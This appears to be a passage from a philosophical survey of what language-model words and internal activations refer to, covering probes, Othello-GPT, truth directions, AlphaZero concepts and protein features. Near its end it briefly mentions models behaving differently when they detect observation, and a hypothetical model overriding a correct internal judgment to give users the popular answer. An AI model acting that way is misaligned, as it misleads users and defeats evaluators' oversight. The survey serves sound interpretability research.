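They regard the reader as the most promising option for bibliotechnism, but they prefer to explain the reference by saying that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it, and assuming that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. The new names would then be evidence that models have such states.

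A defender of inheritance could answer that Kripke allows people to introduce a name by description. The words in the description inherit their reference, and the new name refers to whoever the description fits. But ChatGPT's description of Marion Starlight does not clearly pick out Robespierre, because Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also served on the Committee and died with him. ChatGPT added that Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate, which sounds more like Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution.

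If the name nevertheless refers to Robespierre, something besides the description must pick him out. Perhaps the model would answer "Robespierre" if asked for the figure's real name. That would be evidence that some state in the model connects the new name with Robespierre, though the state need not be an intention. Pepp suggests something of this kind, a basic capacity to have a particular object in mind. Alternatively, when the model began to write, nothing in it may have connected the name with a particular person, and the name may have had no definite reference at that point. Either way, explaining newly coined names, unlike inherited ones, seems to require an account of the model's internal states.

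### The activation after "Peano"

Suppose that when a model uses the word "Peano", the word inherits its reference from human speakers. When the model processes a sentence containing the name, it first divides the text into tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) reports that GPT-4 divides "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model gives each token an initial vector, then revises it layer by layer using information from the surrounding text. Let **v** be the activation in a middle layer just after the model has processed "Peano". Does **v** also refer to Peano?

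Nobody ever used **v** to talk about Peano, and no speaker passed it to the model. The training text contains the word "Peano" but no vectors. The activation at this point would be different in another model, or in the same model if the preceding sentence were changed.

These facts alone do not rule out inheritance. When Luke thinks about Peano, his brain is in a state that no speaker passed to him either. Luke received a name, and his brain developed its own way of processing it. If his thought is about Peano because of how other people have used the name, then a community's usage can fix the content of a state that the community never uses. Burge's arthritis case supports the same conclusion.

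A more specific argument draws on Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Evans wanted to explain how a name can change its reference without anyone intending it, as "Madagascar" did when a name for part of mainland Africa became the name of an island. Koch suggests that the corresponding information in a model is stored data about which words occur near the name. He uses this to argue that the model's words refer, but the idea applies more naturally to **v**, which draws on that data. People wrote much of the relevant text because of what Peano did, so Peano would be the dominant source of the information in **v**.

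However, a thing can produce words that refer without having internal states that refer. A photocopier forms a pattern of electric charge on a drum and uses it to place the toner. The copied word refers to Shakespeare because the word on the biographer's page does, and adding that the charge also refers to him explains nothing more. If a model's words refer only by inheritance, saying that **v** refers may likewise explain nothing more. The comparison with Luke is then less helpful, because Luke has beliefs and we have a reason to regard his brain state as the vehicle of one. The comparison is much better if interpretationists are right that models have beliefs.

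It is also unclear what **v** would inherit. If the model divides "Peano" into "Pe" and "ano", the initial vector for "ano" cannot refer to Peano, since English speakers do not use "ano" as a name and the same token may occur in other words. Later layers combine the pieces, but they also add other information. The word refers only to the man, but **v** may also carry information about his name, the topic of the text and the grammar of the sentence, such as whether a verb is likely to come next.

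All of these have some part in the history of **v**, so Ostertag's problem about oxygen arises again. We could leave the problem to the linguistic community in the case of the word "Peano", because the community had already settled what the word refers to. But no community has settled whether **v** is about Peano or about the name "Peano". To say that **v** takes its reference from the word, we would have to show that it stands for whatever the word stands for, and not for the word itself. A library's catalogue entry for a biography is about the book and not the person the book describes, although the entry would not exist if nobody had written about that person.

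The word and the activation might even differ in reference. Suppose a model is trained on texts whose writers learned the name "Peano" in the normal way but confused him with Gödel, so that everything they wrote under that name came from Gödel's life. On Kripke's account, the model's word "Peano" would refer to Peano. If Evans's idea applies to activations, **v** would refer to Gödel. This is not absurd, because a person can say "Peano" while thinking of Gödel. If so, showing what a model's words refer to would not be enough to show what its activations refer to.

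Inheritance therefore seems to explain the reference of a model's words better than that of its activations. The history of the name makes Peano a possible referent for **v**, but the model's use of **v** has to favour him over the alternatives. If **v** only helped the model continue familiar phrases such as "Peano axioms", we could explain its role by saying that it represents the name. That explanation would be harder to defend if the model formed a similar activation when it read a description of Peano that did not name him, and used that activation to answer the same questions about his life.

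## What the internal states of trained networks refer to

If the activation that a model forms after "Peano" refers to the man, something in how the model uses it must tie it to the man rather than to his name. Researchers can look for such use directly by recording every activation in a network, altering one and running the network again. Nobody can do this as completely with a fox's brain. Researchers have found activations that carry information about grammar, the position in a board game and the truth of sentences, and have shown that networks depend on some of this information. Establishing what the activations refer to is harder, because several properties may have occurred together throughout a network's training.

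### Three tests for an activation

Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activity between a network's input and its output a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word then no longer picks out an especially useful kind of thing. In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard for deciding when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss her three criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Roughly, they are:

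1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information in later processing.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could in principle be wrong about the property.

To apply the first test, researchers run labelled inputs through the network, train a probe to predict the label from the activations alone, and check its predictions on new inputs. Yetman defines the information that a state *R* carries about a feature *Z* as their mutual information:

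*I(R, Z)* = *H(Z)* − *H(Z | R)*

Here *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about *Z*, measured in bits, and *H(Z | R)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know *R*. If a noun is equally likely to be singular or plural, an activation that always reveals its grammatical number carries one bit of information about the noun, and an unrelated activation carries none. The measure is symmetrical, so the noun carries the same amount of information about the activation. But the noun does not represent the activation, so representation must require more than information.

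A probe may also read information that the network ignores. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that it is not obvious what we can infer from a probe's success. The second test therefore requires an intervention, in which researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes to match.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two principles in most theories of mental content. On the information principle, a state represents *X* if it correlates with *X* under the relevant conditions, which might be those of evolution or training. On the use principle, a state represents *X*, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at *X*. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts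 but often leaves their content indeterminate.

Chalmers takes Harding's third criterion to be a requirement that theories leave room for error, not a principle that determines content. This seems right, and it limits what an experiment can establish, because nobody can show that an activation is wrong without first saying what it should be about.

On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Unlike Shea, Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using the map's information, unlike someone who only mops up milk with it. The example is convincing, but Shea relied on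 success to choose between rival contents, so dropping the requirement leaves fewer grounds for choosing between them. Yetman takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

Researchers also have to decide which part of the network to test. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that language models have several kinds of vehicle. Some contents may belong to directions in the space of activations, and others to distances between activations, which a model can use because its attention heads (the components that combine information from different tokens) compare activations.

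### From a probe to a mistake

Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to show how the tests work. A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers might think that a certain activation represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

1. They train a probe on sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. If it does well on new sentences, the activation carries the information.
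2. They remove the information about number from the activation and leave the rest. If the network then produces verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it was using the information. Lasri and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 2022.
3. They look for a mistake. Suppose the network continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and the probe reads the activation as plural. They shift the activation towards singular. If the network now produces "is", there is some evidence that it went wrong because the activation misrepresented the subject.

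Millière and Buckner stress that the first two steps do not show that the activation can be correct or incorrect. A theory of content has to provide a standard of correctness before the third step can begin. The table shows why with three descriptions of the same activation.

| What the activation concerns | Its "plural" reading in "The key to the cabinets" | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|
| The number of the subject | Incorrect | In the activation |
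| The number of the nearest noun | Correct | In later processing, which relies on the wrong noun |
| Which verb form to produce | An instruction, so not a claim about any noun | In whatever produced the instruction |

The intervention in the third step could have the same result whichever of the three descriptions is correct. Testing the network on more sentences would help to distinguish them. If the activation usually matches the subject when the subject and the nearest noun differ, the second description fits badly. If the network also uses the activation later to choose between "it" and "they", the activation is more than an instruction about a verb.

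According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that neuroscientists could explain and predict just as much by calling a neural state a "causal mediator" instead of a representation, and that the case for representation should depend on how higher-level operations use the state. Their argument would apply to networks too. A causal description could list every effect that the activation for grammatical number has on verbs and pronouns, but it would not imply that "are" is an error after "The key to the cabinets". To say that, we need to know what the network or its parts are supposed to do.

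### The Othello network

A well-known early experiment used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict moves. They trained it only on transcripts of games, without giving it the rules or a description of the board.

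Li and colleagues trained probes that could identify what was on each square from the network's activations, for example whether there was a black disc on e4. They also altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, and the network then predicted moves that suited the altered position rather than the one in the transcript. The activations therefore passed the use test as well as the information test.

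These first probes were non-linear. Later in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, could read the board if its labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. This was easier to decode than "black" or "white", and a little algebra suggests why. For an occupied square, let

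- *m* = 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent;
- *p* = 1 if Black is about to move, and −1 if White is;
- *c* = 1 if the disc is black, and −1 if it is white.

Then *c* = *m* × *p*. If the network encodes *m* along one direction and *p* along another, a linear probe can read either. But no weighted sum of *m* and *p* separates black discs from white ones, because colour depends on their product. A non-linear probe can in effect multiply them.

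The whole activation therefore carries information about colour, but the direction for *m* carries little or none by itself if it is each player's turn about half the time. The information principle favours *mine or yours* as the content of that direction. Considerations of use favour it too, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. The word "mine" is still misleading, since the network predicts both players' moves and is neither player.

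It is harder to say whether the direction refers to the board or the transcript. The list of moves determines the position, so every fact about the board corresponds to a fact about the list. If a computer generated the game, nobody placed a disc on a board. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) nevertheless argues that the network's states have the function of carrying information about the actual state of the game, not just about patterns in the text.

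A copying error can make the position that a transcript describes differ from the one on the real board. Suppose a player opens at d3, but the person keeping the record writes c4, and the network's activation then indicates a disc on c4. The activation is wrong if it refers to the real board, but right if it refers to the position the transcript describes. An informational theory favours the transcript, because the activation matches the transcript more closely than any board. A theory like Millikan's can favour the board. Tracking the position helped the network predict later moves because the players chose those moves by looking at the board, and an occasional copying error in the training data would not change that explanation. For computer-generated games, the position stored in the program would have to take the board's place.

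Later work makes it seem less likely that the network has a single map of the board. Millière and Buckner describe 2024 research that found it relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict. They also see no evidence that it uses its board states to try out sequences of future moves. However, Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that some crucial results generalise, citing 2025 work by Yuan and Søgaard. If different rules use the activation for e4 in different ways, that activation's content may be less definite than any of the researchers' labels.

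Similar experiments use ordinary sentences. Chalmers describes one in which a network is given text about a miniature world where, for instance, a key is in a chest, and a probe then recovers whether the chest contains the key. In 2024 Feng and colleagues combined probes for names, for countries and for the connection between them, and recovered propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". As with Othello, the text determines the facts of the miniature world, so a state that tracked only the content of the text would pass these tests as easily as one that tracked where Greg lives.

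### Functions that training confers

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first posted in 2023, published in a journal in February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière give the most developed argument that a language model's internal states can be about the world. They ask how vectors inside a model trained only on text could be about anything outside language, independently of how people interpret them. They answer that a state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and that a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

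They think the first condition is easier to meet. People write about things they have encountered, so text carries information about those things, and a model trained on the text has an indirect connection with them. Most people's connection with enriched uranium is also indirect, but they can still think about it.

For the second condition, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by doing so, such as describing something accurately. Their main argument concerns the training that follows pre-training:

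1. Judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one that is more truthful.
2. An algorithm adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable and the others less so.
3. This process favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and some of them help because they carry information about the world.
4. Those states thereby acquire the function of carrying that information.

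A model trained in this way can still make mistakes. If a state has the function of carrying information about where Greg lives and fails to do so, it misrepresents where he lives.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Many sentences can describe the same situation. Thousands could report that a shop is shut, for instance, and a network that tracks whether it is shut needs fewer parameters than one that memorises how each sentence continues. Training a network to predict efficiently therefore pushes it towards tracking what the sentences are about. Their main example is Othello, and they expect this to happen only in limited domains.

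On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what a model's states refer to depends on the model's history, so there is a version of the Swampman case for models. Suppose someone sets a new model's parameters at random and they happen to match those of a trained model exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the new model's states would have no content, although even brief further training could begin to supply some. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on both models. If this account is right, researchers also need to know how a model was made before they can say what its states refer to.

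As Millière and Buckner explain, Patrick Butlin had already doubted in 2021 that next-token prediction could give a state a function concerning anything outside language. This doubt counts against the argument from pre-training, at least outside domains like Othello, but has less force against the argument from judges' preferences. Even so, the third step might select states that carry information about judges' opinions, as with the raters who had not heard that Poland had moved its capital.

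Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, develops this into a broader criticism. Selection tests a frog's states against the world, because a frog that misses flies goes hungry, whereas training tests a model's states against what counts as good language. When a rater judges an answer false, the model is trained on a score for a piece of text, and it is the rater who connects that score to the world. Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's signal is coupled to the fly, so it stops if the fly disappears. A model's states for "fire" have a causal ancestry in fire, because they come from text by people who had encountered it, but no fire controls them now.

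Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words such as "outside" soon changes, because going outside can kill them. The model keeps recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

The complaint about borrowed standards proves less than Cojocariu wants. A handler decides when to reward a sniffer dog, and the dog's survival doesn't depend on finding explosives, yet its trained response concerns explosives and not the handler's opinion. Cojocariu could answer that the dog, unlike the model, smells the explosives, but the Mars example doesn't show that states without such contact refer to nothing. A map of Earth is still a map of Earth even if it is useless for finding one's way on Mars. The example shows that the model's states are not about the settlers' surroundings, which Coelho Mollo and Millière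 could accept. The point about what enters the training is much harder to answer, because a rater can give the same score to a true answer and to a false one that the rater believes.

Models that act in the world might avoid this problem. In a 2026 summary of their view, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots trained on a combination of images, language and movement, so that some states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. A robot that misjudges the position of a cup will fail to pick it up, whatever anyone believes. On Cojocariu's view, a camera alone would not be enough, because reference depends on a series of encounters that matter to the organism itself, and training on large batches of data doesn't provide them.

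Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue, in Sprevak and Fallon's summary, that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from those of cognitive science and scientific modelling with respect to semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use. If so, the fact that engineers call something a "representation" doesn't show that it refers to anything. But Coelho Mollo and Millière apply conditions from theories of biological representation to what happens in training, rather than relying on how engineers use the word, so the difference between the concepts doesn't by itself refute them.

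Another proposal replaces training history with people's purposes. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A component has one if it contributes to what the whole system is for, even if nobody knows the component exists. For example, Roman concrete lasted well in seawater because some of its minerals formed plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function. Similarly, if people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, one of its states can have the function of carrying information about governments, whatever task it was trained on.

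The view that a model's current use fixes what its states represent suits researchers, who usually want to know how a model does its present job. It also gives contents to the model with accidental parameters as soon as people use it. However, people use the same model for different jobs at the same time, such as answering factual questions and writing convincing lies for a character in a novel. As with Dennett's coin machine in Panama, the content of one physical state would change with the user, so we would have to say what it represents relative to each job.

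### A probe for truth

Suppose a network forms an activation *D* whenever it reads a statement, and a probe can use *D* to sort true statements from false ones. *D* might represent whether the statement is true or whether people widely assert it, since people assert truths much more often than random falsehoods. The two properties nearly coincide in the following invented set of 1,000 statements.

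| | Widely asserted | Not widely asserted |
|---|---|---|
| True | 480 | 20 |
| False | 20 | 480 |

Suppose *D* perfectly tracks whether a statement is widely asserted and is otherwise insensitive to truth. A probe for truth will still be right about 960 of the 1,000 statements. It will be wrong about the other 40, where the two properties differ, and only those 40 can reveal that *D* tracks assertion rather than truth. *D* carries one bit of information about assertion and about 0.76 bits about truth.

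Early experiments on truth ran into a related difficulty. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers, or probes, on the activations that models form for affirmative statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on the negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. This is more informative than chance performance, which could result from guessing. A probe that responded to whether a statement mentions things that belong together would correctly accept "Beijing is in China", but it would also wrongly accept "Beijing is not in China" and wrongly reject "Beijing is not in Peru".

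Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for a belief-like state: it should be accurate, fit coherently with the model's other states, work the same way across subjects, and guide the model's output. A state that marks both a statement and its negation as true fails the coherence requirement.

Newer results are more favourable. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that sufficiently large models encode truth in a clear linear structure. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked across datasets, and their interventions could make a model treat a false statement as true. Friedman and Duede also cite a 2025 paper by Bao and colleagues as evidence that many of the earlier worries can be overcome. Bürger and colleagues, whose work Friedman and Duede call state of the art, found two directions, a general truth direction and one that depends on whether the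 statement contains a negation.

A simplified model shows how the second direction could explain the earlier failures. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the activation is

**a** = *τ* **g** + *τn* **s**,

where **g** is the general direction and **s** is the one sensitive to negation. For affirmative statements *n* = 1, so both directions match truth perfectly, and nothing in the training set tells the probe which to use. If it uses **s**, it reads *τn*, which for every negated statement is the opposite of the truth. In effect, **s** tracks whether the statement would be true without its "not".

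Even the general direction might not represent truth. Negations can separate truth from what people commonly say, since "Beijing is not in Peru" is true but rarely said. They do not separate truth from what most people would accept if asked, because most people would accept that statement and reject "Beijing is not in China". Friedman and Duede suggest other properties that could fit the labels almost as well, including reasonableness and being widely believed by experts. Testing on popular myths and obscure facts would separate truth from popular belief. Separating truth from expert belief would be harder, because researchers usually rely on experts to label the statements.

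Suppose that *D* behaves as in the invented example, and that the model is given the popular myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. *D* takes the value that the probe classifies as "true". The theories differ on whether that value is an error.

| Account | What *D* refers to | Is *D* mistaken about the myth? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step account | Nothing, unless something takes the place of usage | No verdict |
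| Informational theory | Being widely asserted | No |
| Function from pre-training | Being something people are likely to write | No |
| Function from judges' preferences | Being true, or being what judges believe | Yes, or only if the judges know that it is a myth |
| Deployment function of answering factual questions | Being true | Yes |

On the two-step account, English speakers fix the intension of "true", and the facts then fix which statements it applies to. The researchers label their probe's output with that word, so the label is wrong when applied to the myth. But nobody uses *D* this way. Inferring that *D* refers to truth because the label does would confuse the researchers' usage with the network's.

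The corrective dispositions that Cohnitz and Haukioja describe might take the place of usage. To test for them, researchers could give the model measurements that imply the myth is false, without saying so, and see whether *D* changes. Adding a sentence that calls the claim a myth would not be enough, since that might only change which assertions are likely to come next. If *D* changed in many cases of the first kind, including unfamiliar ones, it would be responding to evidence somewhat as Ana does when she takes back "that's water". The *D* of the example would fail this test, because it follows what people assert.

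On an informational theory, what *D* represents depends on which statements we count. *D* carries more information about assertion than about truth in the invented set, but it would carry the same amount about both in a set that excluded myths and obscure facts. An informational theory therefore has to specify the relevant conditions, and training conditions are an obvious choice for a network. The result also depends on which notion of information the theory uses, as Goldstein and Levinstein observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). On Dretske's strict notion, a state cannot carry false information, so if representing were just carrying information in this sense, *D* could never be wrong.

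The functional verdicts differ because the two kinds of training reward different outputs. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the myth wherever people repeat it, so a state that marks the myth as likely performs its function. In the second kind, judges who know the myth is false reward the model for denying it. Most chatbots have gone through both, and the second adjusts states that the first created. If the second stage leaves *D* unchanged and alters only how later layers use it, *D* may keep its old function while another state acquires the function of tracking truth. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the same activations before and after the second stage.

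### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers should start with probes. They are mainly interested in whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and they argue that researchers should first study what models do across many situations. For example, they distinguish believing something from accepting it. A lawyer may accept for a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the stakes. An activation showing that a model treats a statement as true could reflect either belief or acceptance. Researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see how the model responds to find out which.

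They propose varying the model's training or standing instructions, the prompts, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They also borrow examples from an argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that anyone would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. In another example, scientists studied weakly electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After observing how the fish caught prey, they realised that prey produce narrower signals, and applying signals of that kind revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

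The electric fish example supports observing behaviour early, but the discovery also required looking inside the fish. Friedman and Duede accept that work on mechanisms has value and deny only that it is the largest part of the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms misleading at best, because philosophers of science regard behavioural data as indispensable for finding mechanisms. In the Othello experiments, researchers combined the two by changing an activation and then checking which moves the network predicted.

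The functional theories depend partly on a network's behaviour, because they cannot assign content to a state until we know what the network does and what counts as doing it well. Behaviour also helps with the truth example, which needs cases where the true answer differs from the popular one. Researchers can choose these by looking at how a model answers questions about myths.

But behaviour alone may not show what any particular state refers to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues more generally that behavioural evaluation is not enough to fully understand a model. Two models might both repeat the myth about the brain for different reasons. In the first, an activation correctly marks the claim as false, but later layers override it because users tend to like the popular answer. In the second, no activation distinguishes the myth from the truth. Changing the prompt or the stakes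 might expose the difference, but Friedman and Duede themselves warn that models' reports about their own processing are often misleading and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Researchers who found the first model's activation could stop the later layers from overriding it and see whether the model then gave the right answer.

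## Internal states that match no human word

Researchers who look for truth, grammatical number or a disc on e4 in a network's activations start with words whose meanings a community has already settled. They may be wrong to apply a word to an activation, but their claim is clear. Networks may also have states that no existing word fits. If such a state refers to anything, something other than human usage must fix its reference.

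### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The 2022 paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could find many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although the network had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-stage method to look for concepts that human players do not have.

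1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. In each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with worse ones that it had considered. Let *z*⁺(*t*) and *z*⁻(*t*) be the network's activations at step *t* of the chosen and a worse continuation. They looked for a vector *v* such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step, or the reverse if the plan was to avoid something. Many vectors can meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size.
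3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the candidate concept and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it better from activations for AlphaZero's games than from activations for human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

They then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. The grandmasters received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

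| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games would have helped rule this out. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero had such a comparison, and training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training on a concept's own positions.

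In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can attack it, and then retreats. This tempts the opponent to advance a pawn that should protect their king, and the resulting weakness makes a queen sacrifice work later, although the bishop moves seem to waste time. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to push a pawn in front of its own king. One grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four new ones. The researchers suggest that the concept involves exploiting weaknesses for long-term aims, but admit it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

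The vector *v* sorts possible continuations, including ones that nobody has played, so it provides a function much like an intension. But this function resembles the causal function *g*, because whatever *v* ranks higher counts as having more of the concept, so *v* cannot be wrong. AlphaZero's training suggests a standard of error. It rewarded winning, so a state is in error if it leads the program to choose a plan that loses its advantage. But the same standard would apply equally well to a state that represented only "this is good for me". The teaching results count against such a general content, because each concept's positions were especially useful for learning to play other positions of the same kind, though the results do not determine what that kind is.

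It is also unclear whether the network uses these vectors. In the 2023 preprint, the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along vectors for known strategic themes, and it then solved more puzzles on those themes. This supports the method, but the themes already had names and sets of puzzles. Even if AlphaZero does use a new concept, a grandmaster taught with four examples may have learned a different one that agrees with it so far, as quus agrees with plus.

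### A protein without a label

Some cases that seem to lack a word only lack a label. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied ESM-2, a model that learns from proteins much as a language model learns from text, with amino acids in place of words. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation **x** as a combination of a few "features" from a long list:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *fᵢ*(**x**) **d**ᵢ

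Here **d**ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, *fᵢ*(**x**) is how strongly the feature is active, and **b** is a constant. For each layer, the researchers replaced 320 units with 10,240 features.

Feature 939 responds to one amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had a label for this pattern in the Swiss-Prot database. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in another database, InterPro, and found that it does contain a Nudix motif, so the feature's apparent error was a missing label in Swiss-Prot.

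The two-step account describes this well. Biologists' usage fixes what counts as a Nudix box, and facts about proteins then determine which have one, whether or not anyone has labelled them. The feature picked out these proteins more accurately than the database did. But this does not show that the feature refers to Nudix boxes. Biologists care about Nudix boxes because of their role in proteins, whereas ESM-2 learned to predict hidden amino acids, and a recurring sequence pattern would help with that whatever it does in a cell.

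Swiss-Prot's categories fit fewer than 20% of the features, so Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. They tested the descriptions by using them to predict each feature's activation on other proteins, and the median correlation with the real values was 0.72. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that agents based on GPT-5 have annotated all 16,384 features of a larger protein model. These descriptions use existing words, so they cannot show that a feature lacks a human equivalent. Some features also may not correspond to one kind of thing. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, note that it is still hard to identify at scale which features are coherent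 and reliable enough for annotation.

### Removing the human parts of a theory

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever approach the problem by changing the theory of reference. They imagine that a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation, but she wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her credit. With different training data, the same network could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. She also asks what the number 13,483 in the middle of the network means, and the bank answers that no single number there means anything.

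Cappelen and Dever argue that an externalist theory should explain the contents of AI systems, but that existing externalist theories include details that apply only to people. They try to make these details more general. Kripke's account, for instance, relies on speakers' intentions, while their version requires only that something anchors a term to part of the world and something preserves the connection. They apply this to SmartCredit through its causal history. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor, and adjusted it until its scores came close to the assessors'. That history could connect one of its states with high-risk borrowers, much as earlier samples connect "gold" with gold, even if the network has no intentions.

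The history also includes the assessors' opinions, so the approach needs a way to choose between risk and perceived risk. Cappelen and Dever propose that contents should maximise the knowledge of the system's interpreters, not of the system itself. But this may select perceived risk, which is not the answer they want. Suppose the assessors had always exaggerated the risk of lending to people in one district. If SmartCredit copied them closely, its scores would be a better guide to their opinions than to risk, and interpreters might learn more by reading the scores as perceived risk. A score that treated Lucie unfairly would then be correct. A defender could reasonably reply that the bank wants to know about risk, not about assessors, but this makes the content depend on what users want from the system, as it does on the deployment account of function.

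The strategy could in principle apply to states without a human word, since a causal history can involve things that nobody has named. But *high risk* is an obvious candidate because the assessors had already sorted borrowers by risk. AlphaZero learned from the results of its games, and nobody had sorted its plans into kinds that could supply a similar candidate.

### Contents unlike ours

In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever consider whether AI systems might differ too much from people for one general theory to cover both. They discuss whether a system might have contents that people cannot express, and whether different facts might fix what its states mean.

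To illustrate the first, they imagine a community in which people have begun to die younger for no known reason. A program searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and many other sources, and identifies a factor that is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, but it might also cut across categories such as disease and violence, and people would then struggle to say what sort of thing they were looking for. A map-making program could be even harder to understand if it gradually redesigned its maps until they had nothing like names or predicates.

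To support the second possibility, they argue that Kripke's and Burge's arguments depend on how people actually behave. If speakers ignored the history of names and never deferred to anyone, the arguments would not apply to their language. So what fixes meaning could have been different for people, and may be different for a machine. For example, the way an archive selected and stored web pages might help determine what a model trained on that archive means by "snow is white".

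One objection is that this lets anything mean anything. In Cappelen and Dever's example, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex answers that those are human requirements, and that rocks mean things through the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever reply that a relation fixes content only if the contents it assigns can serve the purposes we have for contents. Assigning contents to people helps us assess, among other things, whether they act and reason well. Assigning them to a program that guides an economy could help us assess how well it spots opportunities and acts on them. Assigning them to a rock by the position of its quartz crystals serves no comparable purpose.

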